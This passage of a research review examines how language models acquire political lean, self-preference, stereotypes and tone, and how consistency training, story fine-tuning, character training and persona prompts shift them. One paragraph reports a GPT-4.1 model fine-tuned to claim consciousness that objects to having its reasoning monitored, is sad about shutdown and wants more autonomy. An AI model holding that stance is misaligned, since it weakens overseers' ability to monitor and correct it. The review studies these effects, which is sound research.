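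Under Anthropic's definition, a model could have strong political preferences and still be even-handed. It could also help both sides equally while writing about them in very different ways. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when they asked it for an attack on Christianity, but when they asked for the same attack on Islam, it declined to make a blanket one and instead criticized particular laws, movements and interpretations. Neither answer takes a political position, and the imbalance is visible only when the two are compared.

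Their own test has 50 such pairs of topics, including socialism and capitalism, and gun control and gun rights. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric and framing, and helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of the individual answers. The researchers use both scores because a model that hedges about everything would do well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness, while a model that wholeheartedly argues whatever the user asks for would do the reverse.

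The table shows both scores and the results on Anthropic's test. The second row is a model that Phan and colleagues trained for consistency.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
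| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Before its extra training, Qwen3 14B scored 82 percent on Anthropic's test but 20.9 percent on sentiment consistency, so a model could give both sides similar help while writing about them differently. Anthropic publishes a system prompt that asks Claude to be even-handed. Phan's group found that this prompt raised Claude models' sentiment consistency but lowered their helpfulness by about as much.

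### Consistency training

For each training topic, Phan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to serve as anchors. Qwen3 14B then wrote its own answers during reinforcement learning, and Gemini rated each one from 1 (close to the left anchor) to 5 (close to the right anchor). An answer earned the most for balance at 3, the midpoint. The reward also depended on how useful the answer was:

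reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

Because the two scores are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer with no useful content scores zero, and a noncommittal one scores low. Answers to a second set of prompts were rewarded for helpfulness alone. The method needed only about 1,000 prompts, and nobody had to label any answer as left or right.

The trained Qwen model outscored every leading model in the comparison on both of the researchers' measures. GPT-5.5 judged those results, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned to produce answers that Gemini, the training judge, scores highly. But both judges used the same list of manipulation techniques, so some improvement on these measures was to be expected. The rise from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's test is stronger evidence, because the requests in that test are worded quite differently.

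In this method, neutral means halfway between two machine-written answers. If one answer is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts towards it, and the model learns to treat that shifted position as balanced. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the midpoint may not be where most people agree. They suggest developers might prefer to aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates on policy. Unlike stance-distribution matching, consistency training moves each answer towards the middle, so a person who asks only once is more likely to get a balanced reply.

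The method targets rhetoric more than policy preferences. When Phan and colleagues had the trained model choose between US policy proposals, its choices were somewhat more centrist but stayed in the same range as before. An audit could still find the model left of centre even if it wrote about the two sides much more evenly than before.

None of the training prompts included earlier conversation in which the user revealed their politics. A model could therefore treat socialism and capitalism alike for an anonymous user and still tell Democrats and Republicans what they want to hear. Phan's group suggests that the same training could reduce sycophancy if the anchors were a flattering answer and a contrarian one. To test for both political bias and sycophancy, a developer could send each pair of requests once as a declared Democrat and once as a declared Republican, then check that all four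 answers are equally helpful and similar in tone.

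## What happens to a model's opinions when its character is changed

To test whether an assistant's opinions come from its character, researchers have to change that character, whereas the political experiments changed only who was asking the questions. Giving a model another name, or training it on stories about people who resemble it, can change what it favours. Training a model to take on a chosen character changes its manner more thoroughly, but the main study of that method did not measure opinions.

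### A preference for its own name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used a word-association test. The model receives 16 words, half of them pleasant ("love", "peace") and half unpleasant ("hate", "war"), and writes one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. The score is the percentage of words for which the model writes its own name after a pleasant word or the rival's name after an unpleasant one. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

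On their developers' websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87 and 98 percent. Through OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-4o scored only 51 to 53 percent. The likely reason is that the website adds a system prompt telling the model that it is ChatGPT. Without one, GPT-4o was easily confused about its identity. When asked which version of Claude it was, it usually said Claude 2.0.

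The researchers could therefore assign an identity with a single line, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." The table shows how much each model favoured its real name over a rival's, depending on which name the prompt gave it.

| Model | Rival | Score under its real name | Score under the rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
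| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 90% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 99% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral | 96% | 61% |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 91% | 39% |

The false name lowered every score, and in six of the eight rows the model came to prefer the rival. The effect also appeared with a fictional model, so a rival's good reputation can't explain it. When the prompt said that GPT-4o was "Kingo", GPT-4o favoured Kingo over GPT on 99.9 percent of the words.

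The preference extended to the companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98 percent of words under its own name, but on 10 percent under Gemini's. The name mattered less for the companies' chief executives, since GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either name.

Lehr and colleagues also report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the distance from no preference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In research on people, 0.8 counts as large. GPT-4o's preference over Gemini had a *d* of 2.1 under its own name and −37.5 under Gemini's. The second is extreme mainly because the model gave almost the same answers every time, which makes the standard deviation tiny.

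The test can also turn a slight preference into an extreme score. Even without an assigned identity, GPT-4o's scores varied almost as much as the scale allows. So in a typical reply, it must have given nearly all the pleasant words to one name and nearly all the unpleasant ones to the other, favouring each name about half the time. The line assigning an identity only had to influence which name the model favoured to change the whole score.

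### Ratings of job candidates and software

The effect is much smaller in tasks that resemble real decisions. Lehr's group had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate a security product, a medical chatbot, and a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. Under its own name, GPT-4o rated the chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 when GPT powered it and 4.61 when Gemini did. Under Gemini's name, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. Changing the name moved the gap between the two versions by 0.70 points, the largest shift in the 12 comparisons. The smallest was 0.06.

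The models' ratings varied little, so even small gaps were fairly consistent. If one rating is drawn at random for each of two rival options, the option linked to the model's assigned identity gets the higher rating about 66 percent of the time. A figure of 50 percent would mean no preference.

### Is the model only playing along?

A model that has just read "You are ChatGPT" might only be acting as a loyal ChatGPT would. To test this, Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". They reasoned that a model playing a requested role would then play a neutral one. In the word test against Gemini, GPT-4o's score under its own name fell only from 94 to 84 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's score against GPT stayed at 99 percent. In the six rating comparisons they repeated, the favoured option's advantage fell only slightly, from 66.1 to 64.9 percent.

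The instruction had a larger effect than the word scores show, because the analysis left out refusals. GPT-4o declined 65 of the 480 requests, and 91 under a milder instruction to "be neutral", although it had declined none in the original version against Gemini. Refusing is arguably the most neutral response to a task that asks for insults. The remaining bias also doesn't rule out role-play, since a model could be playing a ChatGPT that considers itself fair and still favours its own side.

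A version with pronouns answers the objection more directly, because it used no system prompt and gave the models no role to play. GPT-4o placed words in a way that favoured "I", "me" and "myself" over "they", "other" and "not me" 99.9 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 78 percent of the time. But people tend to write favourably about themselves, and Lehr's group suggests the models may have learned the association from ordinary text.

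On the persona account, the assistant is always a character, and developers' websites assign its name much as the experiment did. The results are therefore good evidence that a model's evaluations can depend on who the prompt says it is. They are weak evidence about opinions in general, because a new name doesn't necessarily change a model's other traits and every evaluation concerned the model's own brand. The effect may also be weaker in newer models. Four reasoning models named the right model family without being told in 314 of 320 trials, so the researchers left such models out of the identity experiments.

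### Stories about people who resemble the assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) changed models' weights instead of their prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6 on thousands of short stories, none about an AI, in which one human character helps another. They then tested the models in ordinary chats.

One experiment used stories in which a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets and only the narration hinted at how the helper felt about the work. One helper's fingers "paused mid-keystroke", for example. Two judge models removed any story that stated the preference outright. When Kimi K2.6 was then asked to choose between spreadsheet work and giving emotional support, it chose spreadsheets 66 percent of the time after stories about helpers who liked them, 43 percent after neutral stories, and 16 percent after stories about helpers who didn't like them. The stories in which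 helpers liked spreadsheets also made the model more likely to choose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books or films, although no story mentioned either.

To find out which characters influence the assistant most, the researchers put two kinds of helper in the same training set and gave each a different odd habit. When someone said "don't", polite helpers talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the habits swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn. Kimi K2.6 showed the polite helper's habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10 percent. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the pattern, so the model had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

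The same method showed that GPT-4.1 is more likely to adopt a habit from helpers linked to elite universities. The researchers wrote the stories with a placeholder for a university's name on mugs and sweatshirts, then filled in either an elite university such as Yale or MIT or a less prestigious one such as Middle Tennessee State. The helpers were otherwise alike. The model adopted the elite helpers' habit, comparing things to otters or octopuses, in 49.6 percent of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7 percent.

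### A shift in moral beliefs

A further experiment replaced the habits with moral views. In each story, one character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. Some models were given stories in which characters from elite universities defended future generations and the others defended people alive today, and some were given the reverse. For a control group, the researchers assigned the universities at random.

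| GPT-4.1 trained on | Future-focused answers in free text | Choice of future-focused charities |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Stories with universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Stories in which elite characters defend the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Stories in which elite characters defend the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Switching which view the elite characters held moved the free-text answers by 34 percentage points and the charity choices by 27. This is the study's most direct evidence that a model's moral opinions depend on who holds them in its training data. Compared with the control, most of the movement in free text came from elite characters who defended the future, while most of it in charity choices came from those who defended the present.

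Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers by itself. In the control group, training on stories in which university and opinion were unrelated raised the rate of choosing future-focused charities by 53 points, about twice the effect of switching the characters' views. Researchers who compared a model only before and after training could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of character.

Deference to prestigious speakers might explain the moral results, but it explains the otter habit less naturally, because that habit involves no claim a model could defer to. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the network represents the assistant as more like a graduate of an elite university. Post-training may have caused this resemblance indirectly, by making the assistant an expert on many technical subjects.

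The results also complicate the persona selection model. Stories about a stranger who mentions bees give no direct evidence about what the assistant is like, yet the assistant starts mentioning them too. The researchers propose that the network learns to continue from an internal state, and that a helpful person in a story and an assistant in a chat produce similar states. If so, a model's opinions could come partly from characters who merely resemble the assistant. It is unclear how strong this effect is in real training, because the university objects appeared five to eight times per story, and mixing the stories with pretraining-like text substantially weakened the effect in tests on a base model.

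### Training a character from written principles

Maiya and colleagues' method, Open Character Training, changes the assistant's character directly. It first trains the model through DPO on answers that follow written principles, then fine-tunes it on what it writes about its new character. One principle for the humorous character was "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The model's own writing adds details that the principles left out. For example, a version of Llama trained to be nonchalant wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

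To test how durable the characters were, Maiya's group told the models in eight ways to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify which of the 11 characters each answer came from. On average, it identified the character more reliably for the trained models than for models given a character by system prompt or by steering. The models given a system prompt often lost the character completely and went back to sounding like ordinary assistants.

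In another test, the original model answered a question, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the self-generated data, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so training on that data made the characters noticeably more stable.

The classifier may have been recognising tone, and a sarcastic or poetic tone is easy to spot. Maiya and colleagues did not survey the models' opinions before and after training, but they say the method changes manner more than content. That would mean a new character does not necessarily bring new views, and their examples fit this. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help. When a user suggested that vaccines were mostly a way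 for doctors to make money, the sarcastic version mocked the idea.

### Before-and-after measurements

Later experiments have measured preferences more directly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote principles for a cautious character that would take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but would still take a 75 percent chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. They trained two Gemma and two Qwen models to answer as if these principles were always in the prompt. All four models could follow the principles when the prompt included them. After training, the Gemma models made the intended choice almost as often without the principles in the prompt, while the Qwen models improved much less.

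The principles stated the preference outright, so this result shows that character training can instil a preference, but not that opinions follow from a character. All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, and this change is more informative because it was unintended.

Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious, then examined opinions that were not in the training data. According to a summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model expressed objections to having its reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down and a desire for more autonomy. The shifts were smaller in two open-weight models. A commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* objected that these views follow obviously from the claim to be conscious. Even if they do, the training changed the model's opinions by changing how it described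 itself. But because of this objection, the result is evidence only about opinions on how people should treat the model.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest effect on political opinions. Before the usual fine-tuning, one copy of a model read documents that explained a taste in cheese by pro-American values, and another copy read documents that explained the same taste by affordability. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the first copy moved towards pro-American positions on policy questions, and the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. The conversations can't explain the difference, but the first copy may have learned its political positions directly from the documents rather than inferred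 them from a character.

### Which changes last

The size of a shift in a model's opinions is a poor guide to how well it lasts. A single line in the prompt reversed almost all of GPT-4o's word choices, but the preference disappeared when that line was removed. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious changed its preferences more than fine-tuning did. Training on stories and character training change the model's weights, so their effects remain when the prompt is empty. Of the three methods, only character training has passed tests in which the prompt told the model to drop its character.

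Developers usually train a model in several stages, but none of the three main studies tested whether the change would last through a full round of further post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that how well a model's opinions survive later training depends on the training method. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to favour Democrats' or Republicans' survey answers to different degrees. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mix of answers then brought every copy back to roughly equal agreement with the two parties, but DPO on a balanced mix left most of the original lean in place. Opinions were also more stable when successive training stages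 favoured the same party. Among copies that ended up favouring Republicans, a prompt designed to override the learned view changed 10 percent of answers if the first stage had been neutral, and 2 percent if it had also favoured Republicans. The second group already leaned further towards Republicans before the prompt, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers trained the opinions directly, so it remains unknown whether opinions acquired through a character last as long.

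Character training could provide the strongest evidence that a deployed assistant's opinions come from its character, provided that the training principles did not mention the opinions being measured. Maiya's group has released its trained models, so researchers could give them the Pew questions now. The poetic and mathematical characters would suit this test because neither description has anything to do with politics. The comparison would need a control model with the same amount of training but no new character, because the charity experiment showed how far fine-tuning alone can move answers. If a character shifted opinions in the same direction in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the control did not, the character would be the likely cause. The test would also need to be repeated on larger models.

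## Personality prompts as a remedy for biased sentiment

If a model's character affects what it favours, a kinder character might make it fairer. Telling a model to act as an agreeable or honest person takes one sentence and no training. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommended such prompts as a simple safety measure. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) found that they mostly change a model's tone and do not reliably reduce its bias. The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

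### How researchers score tone

Both studies used VADER, a program that scores sentiment, or how positive or negative a text sounds. It looks up a text's words in a list of words rated as positive or negative, then uses a set of rules to combine the ratings into a score from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues counted a text as positive if it scored 0.5 or more and as negative if it scored −0.5 or less, whereas Feng and colleagues averaged the scores. Other researchers use a classifier trained on rated texts or ask a language model to judge the tone.

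A positive text can still contain a stereotype. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) had models fill in blanks in sentences about various groups and scored the results with a classifier. The classifier labelled a sentence about a Hispanic mother-in-law who "grew up learning how to be a good wife" as positive. It labelled as negative another model's objection that a prompt about Hispanic people was perpetuating harmful stereotypes.

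### The assistant's default tone

*CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, describes a positivity bias reported in several earlier studies, where text by language models tends to sound more positive than text by people. Whether post-training causes this is less clear, because there seems to be no clean comparison of tone between base models and the assistants trained from them.

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr compared base and post-trained versions of models on 2,106 fill-in-the-blank prompts. Post-training raised the share of positive completions in all three Llama pairs (from 18 to 25 percent in Llama 3 8B, for example) but lowered it in five of the six Gemma pairs. However, the base models gave no usable completion for 37 to 85 percent of the prompts, so the figures for the two versions of a model are often based on different prompts. GPT-4o-mini, which has no public base version,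 was the most positive model, with 48 percent of its completions positive and 7 percent negative.

Two other comparisons suggest that post-training is only part of the explanation. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), base models' sentences about the writer's own group were 93 percent more likely to be positive than those about outsiders. Instruction-tuned models were less hostile to outsiders but did not favour the writer's own group significantly less.

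*SoundnessBench* (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judge 327 research proposals that experts had already assessed. Both versions recognised about 93 percent of the sound proposals but only 19 percent of the weak ones, so the model's judgements were too favourable even before it was tuned to be an assistant. With a harsher prompt, the tuned version recognised 89 percent of the weak proposals but only 17 percent of the sound ones. The prompt made the model's judgements less favourable but did not make it better at telling good proposals from bad.

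### How assistants describe their users

Assistants are especially positive about the person they are talking to. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small models write messages as users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous" or "vicious and lethargic". Each model then read its own messages and said whether the writer was warm or cold. In one version, the user asked for the model's impression "of me". In the other, the model judged the writer of a quoted text. Slightly under half of the messages came from users with warm traits.

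| Share of writers called warm | Assistant, "me" | Assistant, author of a text | Base model, "me" | Base model, author of a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 21% | 97% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 53% | 48% | 7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99% | 68% | 100% | 99% |

All three assistants called nearly every user warm, but judged the same messages much less generously when someone else had supposedly written them. Post-training may have caused this politeness in Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version called only about half of the users warm. The other two base models called almost everyone warm, and all three called almost everyone competent. The base models also received differently worded prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

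The assistants' activations contained more information than their answers did. Simple classifiers could use these activations to tell warm writers from cold ones with 80 to 90 percent accuracy. They rated texts in African American Language as less competent, and slightly less warm, than matched texts in mainstream American English. An assistant can therefore describe all its users in the same friendly way while representing them differently internally. The assistants also tended to hedge more when replying to users the classifiers rated as less competent.

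### Kinder personas and the gap between groups

Feng and colleagues tested whether a personality prompt changes more than the tone of a model's answers, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The first two are small models from 2024, so only DeepSeek-V3.2 is much like a current assistant.

The personalities came from HEXACO, a framework with six traits: honesty–humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. A high and a low version of each trait gave 12 personas to compare with the default assistant. For example, the agreeable persona forgives wrongs, judges others leniently and controls its temper, while the disagreeable one holds grudges and angers easily.

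The models mostly described themselves as the prompts specified. On a 100-item questionnaire, the high version of a trait generally scored above the default and the low version below it, though Llama's conscientious persona scored almost the same as the default. The other tests matter more, because a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to its behaviour.

In one of them, the models continued the openings of Wikipedia-style sentences about people of different genders, races and religions, and about political ideologies. The personas clearly changed the tone. For many traits, both the high and the low version wrote more positively than the default assistant. The scores for different groups tended to rise and fall together, which is why the researchers also measured the differences between groups:

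between-group sentiment gap = average, over all pairs of groups, of the absolute difference between their mean scores

With three groups at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.133. Some hypothetical personas show how the gap behaves:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.133 |
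| Persona that adds 0.20 to every group | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| Persona that helps the favoured group most | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Persona that reverses the order | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.133 |

The first two personas raise the average equally, but one leaves the gap unchanged and the other doubles it. The last row shows a limitation of the measure: it does not record which group scores higher. A smaller gap is also not always better, because one of the 12 political ideologies in the test is fascism, and an accurate sentence about fascism will usually sound more negative than one about democracy.

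Testing 12 personas on three models in four subject areas gave 144 changes in the gap. The 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero for only a small minority of these changes, and about seven would do so by chance. The table shows the gap for the default assistant and for the agreeable persona, the most obvious candidate for a remedy.

| Default → agreeable | Gender | Race | Political ideology | Religion |
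|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.170 → 0.073 | 0.152 → 0.037 | 0.178 → 0.142 | 0.076 → 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.189 → 0.133 | 0.066 → 0.089 | 0.148 → 0.184 | 0.159 → 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 → 0.023 | 0.119 → 0.054 | 0.173 → 0.215 | 0.114 → 0.149 |

The gap shrank in seven cases and grew in five. Of these changes, the paper singles out only the fall in GPT-4o-mini's racial gap as reliable. Other personas widened the same model's religious gap, and the disagreeable persona raised Llama's gender gap from 0.064 to 0.363.

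These results show that kinder personas do not reliably close the gap, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it stays the same. Most groups had only about 50 continuations. GPT-4o-mini's default gender gap of 0.170 has a confidence interval from 0.041 to 0.300, so the study could easily have missed a persona that halved it. Judging from the width of that interval, a model that treated both genders alike would still show a gap of about 0.05 by chance, which is close to Llama's default.

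### A second scorer

To check VADER, Feng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate 3,891 of the continuations from −3 to 3 without telling it which model or persona had produced them. Its ratings correlated moderately (0.45) with VADER's scores. In 75.7 percent of the 144 cases, the two methods gave the same answer on whether a persona made the tone more positive or more negative, which supports the finding that personas change tone.

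The scorers agreed on whether the gap had grown or shrunk in only 54.2 percent of cases, hardly better than chance. We would expect this if most personas barely change the gap, because the scorers would mainly be disagreeing about noise. But it also means that the few apparent changes, including the narrower racial gap in GPT-4o-mini, might not appear with a different scorer. The check used only four prompts per group, too few to show which of those changes are real.

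### Stereotyped answers

The stereotype questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes, some of which leave out the information needed to answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab through an app, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that the scene doesn't say. The bias score simplifies to

bias = percentage of answers that fit the stereotype − percentage that go against it

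Feng and colleagues found that the default assistants did well on some heavily studied subjects but badly on others. GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender, race and sexual orientation, 46.7 on social class and 70.0 on physical appearance. No persona consistently lowered the scores, and several raised them. The dishonest persona had the largest effect. With it, Llama 3.1 8B scored the maximum of 100 on both physical appearance and social class.

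The high default scores are hard to reconcile with other results for the same model and benchmark. Wang and colleagues reported GPT-4o-mini's default bias as 0.8 on physical appearance and −6.6 on social class. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr found an average close to zero (0.5). All three studies used the same formula, so the difference can't come from the metric.

The choice of questions might explain the discrepancy. The category scores that Feng and colleagues quote are all multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be if each category had about 30 questions. A random sample of that size would not move a score from 1 to 70, but 30 consecutive questions might, because BBQ generates many questions from each template and the sample could cover only a few scenes. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the finding that stereotyped answers persist under every persona is weaker than the scores suggest.

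### Word associations

In the last test, the models assigned each word to one of two identities. Given "white" and "black", for example, GPT-4o-mini put every word about innocence with "white" and every word about crime with "black". The score is 1 if all the assignments fit the stereotype, 0 if they show no pattern, and −1 if they all go against it. The default average scores were 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.00 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.93 for Llama. Most personas did not change the score, and the largest shift was −0.43.

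Feng and colleagues argue that personas affect how a model expresses itself on the surface but barely change its underlying associations. They point out that scores at the maximum could still have fallen a long way. However, the test could miss a real reduction in bias, because the models had to choose one of two identities for every word and the researchers recorded only the most probable answer. A persona could lower the probability of a stereotyped choice from 95 to 60 percent without changing the answer or the score.

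Word choices are also output, so they do not directly show what has changed inside the network. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr compared internal activations between base and instruction-tuned models, though not between personas, and found them very similar. The tuned models often answered "unknown" when BBQ allowed it, but some showed stereotyped preferences on another benchmark that offered only two groups to choose from. This fits the idea that a model can learn to avoid biased answers without losing the associations behind them, although the activations could be very similar overall even if those associations had changed.

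### The evidence for agreeable and honest personas

Wang and colleagues gave nearly the same personality descriptions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. When the models continued sentences chosen to provoke abuse, the agreeable persona lowered the average toxicity score from 20 to 9 out of 100, while the disagreeable persona raised it to 34. The scores came from Perspective, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Lower toxicity benefits anyone who would otherwise read the abuse, whether or not the model treats groups equally.

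The evidence on stereotypes is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured a trait's effect as the difference between its high and low versions. Comparing each persona with the default assistant gives a different picture:

| Average BBQ bias | Default | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.55 | 0.54 | 3.39 | 0.72 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.50 | 1.54 | 6.41 | 1.50 | 2.72 |
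| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.07 | −0.36 | 1.85 | −0.17 | −0.39 |

Most of the effect of agreeableness comes from the disagreeable persona making the bias worse. The agreeable one improved GPT-4o-mini's average by about one point and didn't change Llama's. These averages can hide bias, because positive scores in some categories cancel negative scores in others. The agreeable persona lowered the average absolute score from 2.9 to 2.2 in GPT-4o-mini, from 3.8 to 3.7 in Llama and from 2.0 to 1.7 in Qwen. A kind persona may therefore help slightly. Avoiding a hostile one matters more, and the two studies largely agree on this.

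They differ most over free text. The overall score that Wang and colleagues used for it improves when more continuations are positive and fewer are negative or toxic, and nothing in it compares groups. The agreeable persona raised the share of positive continuations from 30 to 52 percent on the same kind of Wikipedia-style openings that the later study used. Their breakdown by group makes it possible to calculate the gap as well, here in percentage points of positive continuations averaged over the three models:

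| Between-group gap | Default | Agreeable | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8.0 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Race | 8.3 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Religion | 6.3 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| Political ideology | 16.0 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 7.0 |

By this measure, the agreeable persona narrowed the racial gap but widened the gaps for gender and religion. Some religious groups had few prompts, so their figures are noisy. Still, the results of the study that recommends agreeable personas are much like those of the study that doubts them. The tone improves for every group, but the differences between groups do not consistently shrink. The choice of metric explains this part of the disagreement, but not the conflicting BBQ scores.

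The dishonest persona had by far the smallest gaps. Its prompt described someone who flatters people to get what they want, and 91 percent of its continuations were positive. When nearly every text about every group is positive, the groups can't differ much. Wang and colleagues warn against using this persona, because users could lose trust in a model that flatters everyone and might make bad decisions on its advice. Looking only at the gap can therefore be as misleading as looking only at the tone.

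### Asking a model to reconsider

Other forms of persona prompt have also given mixed results. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested models with assigned demographic identities on hate-speech detection. It found that the models kept the same biases and flagged too much text as harmful under every identity.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested a prompt that told models to avoid bias by considering the views of two contrasting groups, such as men and women. On BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer, the prompt raised the bias score of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.8 to 9.3 and lowered that of the 70B version from 4.1 to 1.5. But the larger model's wrong answers also rose, from 8 to 20 percent. If every wrong answer named one of the two groups,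 stereotyped answers rose from about 6 to 11 percent, and the bias score fell only because answers that went against the stereotype rose even more.

A longer procedure worked better. The model answered as a member of each group and as a neutral member of the public, and each persona then revised its answer over three rounds after reading the others' answers. Finally, the model dropped the personas and gave its own answer. This cut the bias score to 2.8 in the 8B model and 0.3 in the 70B model, and both gave fewer wrong answers. But when the scene did contain the answer, the smaller model's bias rose from 7.1 to 8.8.

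The personas may not be the main reason for the improvement. A debate between three copies of the model without assigned identities lowered the scores on the same unanswerable questions almost as far, to 3.4 and 0.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the model review several answers before choosing one.

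## Correcting survey answers after the model has given them

Stance-distribution matching changes how a developer trains a model, and activation capping changes the model's internal computations, so both need access that most survey researchers lack. Researchers can instead adjust the answers afterwards without changing the model, as Ziaei did with prior mixing. Some adjustments use only the model's own output, but those that compare it with people's answers can correct more.

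### Combining a model's answers with its stated percentages

A model can choose one option when it answers a question but give another the highest percentage when it states a percentage for each option. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (*Speak vs. Know*, 2026) had three open-weight assistants with 32 to 72 billion parameters answer World Values Survey questions as typical respondents from 66 countries and regions. On 37 percent of questions, the option with the highest token probability was not the one with the highest stated percentage. Overall, the stated percentages were closer to people's answers than the token probabilities were.

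Liu and colleagues combine the two distributions in a weighted average:

mixture = *w* × behaviour distribution + (1 − *w*) × stated distribution

Suppose the narrow model from the earlier example about worry, which puts 90 percent of its probability on option 2, states percentages that favour option 1:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total variation from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | – |
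| Behaviour distribution | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Stated distribution | 38% | 32% | 18% | 12% | 0.05 |
| Mixture, *w* = 0.07 | 35.7% | 36.1% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 0.04 |
| Mixture, *w* = 0.45 | 23% | 58% | 12% | 7% | 0.23 |

A weight of 0.07 is enough to put option 2 first. Option 1 leads by 6 points in the stated distribution and option 2 leads by 85 in the behaviour distribution, so *w* only has to exceed 6 / (6 + 85), or about 0.066. If those leads were 30 and 20 points, *w* would have to exceed 30 / (30 + 20), or 0.6.

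The researchers fit one weight for each model and survey, which has to suit both kinds of question. They choose the weight that minimises

distance of the mixture from the stated distribution + λ × shortfall of the model's top answer

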